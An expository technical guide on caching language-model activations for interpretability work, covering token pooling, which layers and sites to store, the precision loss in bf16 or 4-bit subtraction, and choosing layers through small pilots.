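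**Dropping start tokens.** Many models place a special token at the beginning of every text. Because no other token comes before it, its activation is the same in every text, and a single stored copy can replace millions. Ghosh and colleagues removed start tokens and also any activation more than ten times as long as a reference value. This length filter also removes massive activations at other positions, so the stored data can't be used to study them.

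**Dropping padding.** Software that processes several texts at once adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. These tokens don't affect how the model processes the text, and their activations carry no information about it. If texts average 300 tokens in batches padded to 1,024, padding makes up 71% of a cache that stores every position. Padding can be left out without losing information, but the software must then record where each text ends. If the padding comes after the text, a program that takes the final position will store the activations of a padding token instead of those of the text's last token.

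### One vector per text

Probes for a property of a whole text usually need one vector per example, so pooling reduces the token activations to one. The simplest rule keeps only the last token, which is the only one that attends to every other token in the text (*Follow the Features*, 2026). For a 400-token text, storing one vector instead of 400 makes the cache 400 times smaller.

Mean pooling stores the average of all the activations, which takes the same space. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, scoring the average gives exactly the same result as scoring each of the $T$ tokens and averaging the scores:

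$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot x_t + b\right)$$

A stored average is therefore enough to train and run any linear probe that uses mean pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token before averaging because this also produces a heatmap of which tokens raised the score, which a stored average can't provide. The equation fails for SAEs because their encoder sets most features to zero, so the features of an average activation differ from the average of the tokens' features.

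Other pooling rules require storing every token's activation. An attention probe learns a query vector that gives each token a weight, then classifies the weighted average. The weights change during training, so the average cannot be computed in advance. Max pooling over probe scores has the same problem, since the highest-scoring token depends on the probe. Taking the largest value in each channel across tokens gives a single vector that a cache can store, but that vector cannot be used to find the token with the highest probe score.

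*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the most systematic comparison, tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The table gives the average AUROC of linear probes, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical average over windows | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
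| Mean over all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum in each channel | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The small differences between the average scores deserve little weight. The last token beat the mean on Llama but lost to it on the other two models, and the averages include many concepts so easy that every rule does well. On concepts of medium difficulty, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113, enough to matter for a practical classifier. Four concepts scored only about 0.4, clearly below guessing, which suggests that something in the test biased the probes. Agarwal built the negative examples for these concepts by rewriting the positive ones, and such near-identical pairs may be the cause.

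Smaller comparisons don't agree on a winner:

- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental topics and max pooling for the other two.
- *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested two large models. On one dataset, averaging the last five or ten tokens was often as good as using the last token alone, and on the other it was often worse.
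- *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that average pooling did poorly on short stories, probably because uninformative tokens diluted the signal. A learned weighting often settled on a single token.
- *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that mean-pooled probes were less accurate than attention probes, yet their directions steered the models better than those of attention probes trained without regularization.

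A probe trained on one kind of position may also fail on others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated a direction from last-token activations and applied it to every token, taking the highest score. This was less accurate than reading only the last token. The result shows that a cache of last tokens is a poor basis for a monitor that will score every token as a model writes it. It doesn't show that token-level probes are worse, because the paper did not estimate a direction from all positions.

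No single rule for selecting or combining tokens works best in every case, so it makes sense to store the results of several. Storing the last token, the mean and the channel-wise maximum takes three vectors, less than 1% of the 400 needed to store every token of a 400-token text. Where position matters, as in the blinker experiment, the team can add averages over parts of the text or image. Attention probes and heatmaps require all the tokens for at least a subset of the texts.

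### Storing averages over many texts

Some analyses don't use individual examples, so a cache can store running totals instead of activations. For each class of text, the software keeps a count, a sum and, if needed, a covariance matrix, and updates them after every batch. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a covariance matrix takes 67 MB in fp32, however many tokens went into it. These totals are enough to compute principal components, steering vectors based on differences between averages, and the means and standard deviations needed for standardized 4-bit storage, but not to train an SAE.

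In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used averages to track how a model's neurons respond to 188 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. Wilam gave about 569,000 short programs to each of 61 versions of OpenCoder-1.5B, including 59 saved at different points in its training. For each element, Wilam compared programs that use it with programs where the same word appears in another role, for example inside a comment. This comparison gives one number per element for each of the model's 147,456 neurons, which is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of programs.

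Averages, which took 27.6 GB per version of the model, were enough for that result and for checking that a second set of programs gave a similar one. Other checks required the activations for individual programs. For example, to test whether a difference could arise by chance, Wilam shuffled the labels of the two sets and recalculated the difference, which is impossible with only the two averages.

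Wilam therefore also kept the neuron activations for individual programs, but only for 31 of the 188 elements and at four of the 61 versions. These took 147 GB, compared with the 890 GB needed for all the elements at the same four versions. The saving came from storing a representative subset of elements rather than averaging. At the same rate, individual activations for every element at all 61 versions would have taken about 13.6 TB.

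The 31 elements all passed the chance tests, but the other 157 remain untested. Wilam had also grouped token positions into 20 categories before averaging, so trying a grouping that cuts across them would require a new recording for every element outside the 31.

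## Which layers and sites should be stored?

Storing one layer of Llama-3.1-8B instead of all 32 makes the cache 32 times smaller. This works well if researchers know which layer they need, but many don't at the start of a project. Probes often work best in the middle or later layers, but the best layer varies so much with the model and task that a small pilot on every layer is a better guide than a fixed rule. Skipping a layer also matters less if software can rebuild it from the rest of the cache.

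### Rebuilding what the cache leaves out

Every cache should store the token IDs of all text, including any that the model generated. They take little space, and the exact same model can recompute the activations at every layer and site from them.

The residual stream after layer 16 is enough to recompute layers 17 to 32 if the cache holds it for every token of a text, in order, because the later layers of a standard transformer receive nothing else from the earlier ones. This saves half of the forward pass, but each vector takes 2,048 times as much space as a token ID, so few projects would store the vectors for this purpose alone. Recovering layer 15 from layer 16 is not practical.

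Recomputing a token's later layers from a stored layer requires the stored vectors of all earlier tokens in the text, because attention combines them with the token's own vector. Storing the first 100 tokens of a text is therefore enough to recompute later layers for those tokens, but storing 100 random tokens is not.

Some steps treat each token separately, so they still work on a sample. The last layer's residual stream gives the next-token probabilities, and the input to an MLP block gives its output. This makes the point between the attention block and the MLP block especially useful. In models such as Llama, the software normalizes the residual stream at that point, $x_{\text{mid}}$, runs the MLP on the result, and adds the output back:

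$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

Storing $x_{\text{mid}}$ therefore gives access to the MLP's input, its output and the residual stream after it, but requires running one MLP block on each stored vector. Storing $x_{\text{post}}$, the more common choice, doesn't give access to any of the others. Pythia models have no such midpoint, because their attention and MLP blocks both start from the same residual stream.

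### Why subtraction needs precision

By the same equation, the MLP's output is the difference between two residual vectors, $x_{\text{post}} - x_{\text{mid}}$. The attention block's output is likewise $x_{\text{mid}}$ minus the residual stream at the start of the layer. In exact arithmetic, storing two residual vectors per layer would be enough to recover the outputs of both blocks. If the cache holds only $x_{\text{post}}$ for each layer, subtracting one layer's vector from the next layer's gives only the sum of the two outputs.

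Rounding can ruin this subtraction. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.5 apart. If a channel is at 100 and a block adds 0.1, 100.1 rounds to 100 and the difference is zero. An update of 0.3 is recovered as 0.5. fp16 values are 0.0625 apart in this range, so an update of 0.1 is recovered as 0.125. At Gemma 3 27B's peak of 696,320, bf16 values are 4,096 apart, and any update smaller than 2,048 is lost.

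The error can be large even in vectors without such extremes. If each stored vector has a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the two errors are independent, and the block's output is a fraction $r$ as long as the residual vector, the relative error of the recovered output is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}{r}$$

The table uses the storage errors given earlier for GPT-2 small and assumes that the block's output is a tenth as long as the residual vector.

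| Format | Error in each residual vector | Error in the recovered output |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| bf16 (estimated) | 0.16% | 2.3% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 0.55% | 7.8% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 10.3% | 146% |

A 4-bit cache of the residual stream may be good enough for training an SAE but useless for recovering what a block added to the stream.

A model that runs in bf16 also loses the update of 0.1 in its own residual stream. Subtracting the stored vectors then gives the change that later layers received, but not the output that the block computed. To train a transcoder, researchers therefore need to record the MLP's output or recompute it from the MLP's input.

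Subtraction also cannot recover the outputs of individual attention heads, because the model has already mixed them. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues recorded the head outputs before this mixing. They recorded the MLP output after a final normalization step, so it is exactly the vector that Gemma 2 adds to the residual stream.

### Matching the layers to the analysis

Each analysis needs a different combination of layers and tokens.

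| Analysis | Layers and sites | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer | One site | A random sample |
| Probe with an unknown best layer | Every layer, or evenly spaced ones | One or a few per text |
| Patching at many layers | Every layer, at the sites to patch | The donor tokens to patch in |
| Crosscoder | A few chosen layers | The same sample at each layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs and outputs at every layer | The same sample at each layer |

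Projects that store few tokens can usually afford every layer. The hard choices arise in SAE training, which needs millions of tokens per site.

Gemma Scope covered every layer and three sites per layer for the 2B and 9B models, because Lieberum and colleagues considered full coverage essential for tracing computations through a model. They covered less where training was expensive. For the 27B model, they trained SAEs only on the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46. They also trained the largest dictionaries, with about a million features, at only three layers in each of the smaller models. In all three models, these layers lie roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

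For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind again trained small SAEs at every layer and kept the largest dictionaries for selected layers, this time at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. It also used activations from these four layers to train crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one shared dictionary for several layers. Each feature in these crosscoders is computed from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones.

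Cross-layer transcoders, such as those that Draye and colleagues train, cannot skip layers in this way. Leaving out a layer removes both its features and one of the outputs to predict. A cache for Llama-3.2-1B needs 32 vectors per token, an MLP input and an MLP output for each of its 16 layers. Storing only the inputs would halve that number, but each read of the cache would then require rerunning all the MLP blocks, which contain most of the model's parameters.

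Cross-layer transcoders are limited by their parameter count as well as by storage. Features at each layer write to all later layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Lieberum and colleagues report that the length and scale of activations vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Each stored site therefore needs its own means and standard deviations for standardization, and a codec that works at one site needs to be tested again at another.

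#### An archive with five layers per model

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, recorded activations from 11 models as they solved 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They kept five evenly spaced layers and every tenth generated token, or one activation in 128 for a 64-layer model. Their public archive, which also includes the generated text, takes up about 3 TB.

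The team tested whether a model's activations take a more direct path through a solution when the problem is harder. They divided the distance between the first and last activation by the length of the path between them, corrected this ratio for solution length, and correlated it with problem difficulty.

On programming problems, the choice of layer made little difference. The correlation for the reasoning models was positive at all five layers, typically between 0.26 and 0.48, and for ordinary chat models it stayed near zero. On logic puzzles, the correlation within a single reasoning model typically ranged from −0.30 at one layer to 0.49 at another, so a team that had stored only one layer could have reported a correlation of the opposite sign. Gjølbye and colleagues used the median of the five layers, which was 0.27 for the typical reasoning model.

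They also wanted to predict a problem's difficulty before the model began its answer. For this they stored activations only at the last token of each prompt, which let them keep every layer.

An archive that stores activations for only every tenth token can't be used to recompute later layers or follow changes from one token to the next. Other researchers can still get the missing activations by running the models on the saved text. This is much faster than repeating the original runs, which took weeks to months because saving activations slowed generation so much.

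### Which layers carry the most usable information?

The last layer is a common default but rarely the best choice for a language model. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the activations from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

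Part of this improvement may come from comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent result. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized in the training task, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. Their tests on image models support this. Four models with other training tasks did best at their final layers, while a fifth, trained to predict the next patch of an image, did best at its middle layers.

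Recent probe studies place the best layer at very different depths. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used 24 text classification tasks in many languages. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested hallucination detection, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested deception detection, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested the detection of social bias in text.

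| Property | Model | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 classification tasks | Qwen3 | About 70% of the way through |
| 24 classification tasks | Llama 3, Gemma 3 | About 50% |
| Hallucination | Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 68–69% (median) |
| Hallucination | Qwen3 32B | 83–89% (median) |
| Deception | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 31%, 97%, 48%, 44% |
| Social bias | GPT-2 small, BERT-base | Layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases |

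Some of these differences hardly matter. The best layer for deception moves from 31% to 97% of the model's depth between two sizes of Gemma 3, but every layer past 30% had an AUROC above 0.996. The choice matters more for bias, where the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. Such early layers may have done well on bias because the evidence in this test lay largely in particular words. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed eight models for signs that they had read text containing hidden malicious instructions, and found that some had a broad range of equally good layers while others had a narrow one.

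The best layer depends on the dataset as well as the model. In the hallucination study, the median best depth was 58% to 68% on general-knowledge questions and 83% to 89% on medical ones. A layer chosen on one dataset can also work poorly on others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a general validation set to choose layers for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of the probes, this picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes did poorly on most of the actual tests. Moving them to layers 22 and 36 improved some scores and lowered others.

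*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) classifies an activation's whole path through the layers rather than choosing among them, so the cache must include every layer.

Accuracy also depends on the read-off point within a layer. In the study of 24 tasks, choosing the best combination of layer and read-off point raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over the default. The best combination never used the residual stream after the MLP block, which is what most caches hold. The normalized input to the MLP, at about 60% of the model's depth, worked well across models. This is another reason to store $x_{\text{mid}}$, from which this input can be computed.

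### Does similarity between neighbouring layers justify skipping some?

Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each one starts from the previous layer's residual stream and adds to it. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, used this similarity to train one SAE for several layers. They worked with three Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters:

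1. They measured the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers on 10 million tokens, 1% of the training data.
2. They repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. The distance between two groups was the largest distance between any of their layers.
3. They chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within a group, averaged over all groups, stayed below 0.2. Beyond this point, the SAEs' reconstructions became worse more quickly.
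4. They trained one SAE per group on a billion activations, each from a randomly chosen layer of the group.

They left out the last layer, which had a different pattern of errors and needed its own SAE.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Computation saved | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 13.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 18.2% |

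Grouped SAEs left only about 1.5 percentage points more variance unexplained than a separate SAE for each layer. For the same amount of computation, they reconstructed activations better than smaller SAEs trained on every layer. Groups based on angles did slightly better than evenly spaced groups in five of six comparisons. Automatic descriptions of the grouped SAEs' features were about as accurate as those for separate SAEs.

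This shows that neighbouring layers can share a dictionary, not that one layer's activations can replace another's. Ghilardi and colleagues adopted a formula in which a distance of 1 means opposite directions, so a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at this angle differ by 62% of their length, which is more than the 45.5% error of naive 4-bit storage on GPT-2.

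Even when activations are much more similar than this, the difference between them can matter. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the residual stream, the activations before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their difference contains everything the layer computed. Outlier channels can raise the similarity further, because they account for most of the length of both vectors and may barely change from one layer to the next.

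Grouping also did not reduce the number of forward passes, since the savings came entirely from training fewer SAEs. It could reduce storage, because each SAE uses only one randomly chosen layer from its group for each token. Software could choose the layer while writing the cache and store only that layer's vector. For Pythia-410M, excluding the last layer, this would mean storing 9 vectors per token instead of 23. Ghilardi and colleagues did not propose this method. The resulting cache could not be used to study how a token's activation changes from layer to layer.

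Similarity alone is therefore a poor reason to skip a layer. For a probe, comparing accuracy at the stored layers with accuracy at the layers between them is a better test. If accuracy is equal across a range of layers, storing one of them is enough for the property the probe detects. For other uses, a researcher could train a linear map to predict a skipped layer from its stored neighbours and check whether the error is small enough for the planned analysis. No published work appears to have tested this as a way to save storage.

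### A pilot before the large cache

Researchers can find out which layers they need by recording every layer for a small amount of text before recording the full dataset. This pilot needs only one forward pass per text.

1. Choose texts that resemble those in the planned analysis, and set aside others for the final evaluation.
2. Record every layer, and any site that the project might use. Keep running totals for measurements that need no individual activations, such as means, largest values and angles between layers.
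3. Test each layer on the planned task. For a probe this means cross-validated accuracy, and for patching the change in the model's output.
4. Choose one or more layers. If several are nearly tied, the earliest is cheapest, because the forward pass for the large cache can stop there.
5. Test the codec at the chosen sites, then record the large cache together with its token IDs.

For Llama-3.1-8B, storing 16-bit activations for 100,000 pilot tokens at all 32 layers takes 24 GiB, and a large cache of 20 million tokens at one layer adds 153 GiB. Storing all 20 million tokens at every layer would take 4.8 TiB, about 28 times as much as the two stages together. The pilot has to stay small, because a million tokens at every layer would take more space than the large cache.

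*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* illustrates the third and fourth steps. For each of 32 layers, it trained a simple probe that uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes. This takes little computation and works well on cached activations. It then chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. It chose the layers for steering with a separate test, because the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the best place to change it.

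Choosing a layer for an SAE is harder, because 100,000 tokens are too few to train a useful SAE at each layer. If the project concerns a particular behaviour, probes or patching can show where the relevant information lies. For a general-purpose SAE, there may be no labels to test against, but Skean and colleagues found several measures that don't need them, such as how well a layer's activations for a text match those for a slightly altered copy. In Pythia-410M, these measures correlated strongly with performance on the 32 tasks, but nobody appears to have used them to choose a layer for an SAE. A reasonable alternative is to train a few SAEs at layers spread over the depth of the model, as both Gemma Scope projects did.

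### Choosing the layer on separate data

A layer's score on a test set depends partly on chance, so choosing the layer with the highest score favours layers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80% at all 32 layers of a model. With 200 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 86%. With 5,000 examples, it would average about 81%. The real bias is usually smaller, because probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes.

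Two studies measured this bias. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve evenly spaced layers. Depending on the task, the highest score was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points above the score of a layer chosen on separate data. The bias was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final output only because the layer was chosen this way. In another 11, the advantage remained when the layer was chosen on validation data.

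The bias can be avoided without collecting more data. *Character Information in Language Models* divided its examples into three parts. For each part, it chose the layer that did best on the other two and measured that layer's accuracy on that part. It then averaged the three results. Related examples, such as two versions of the same sentence, should stay in the same part.

The same precaution applies to choosing the read-off point, the token position or the codec. Testing three sites at each of 32 layers gives 96 candidates, and in the example with 200 test examples, the highest score would average about 87%. If a team picks a layer this way and stores only that layer, later users of the cache cannot check whether other layers scored as well. Publishing the pilot's scores for every layer takes almost no space and shows users how close the choice was.
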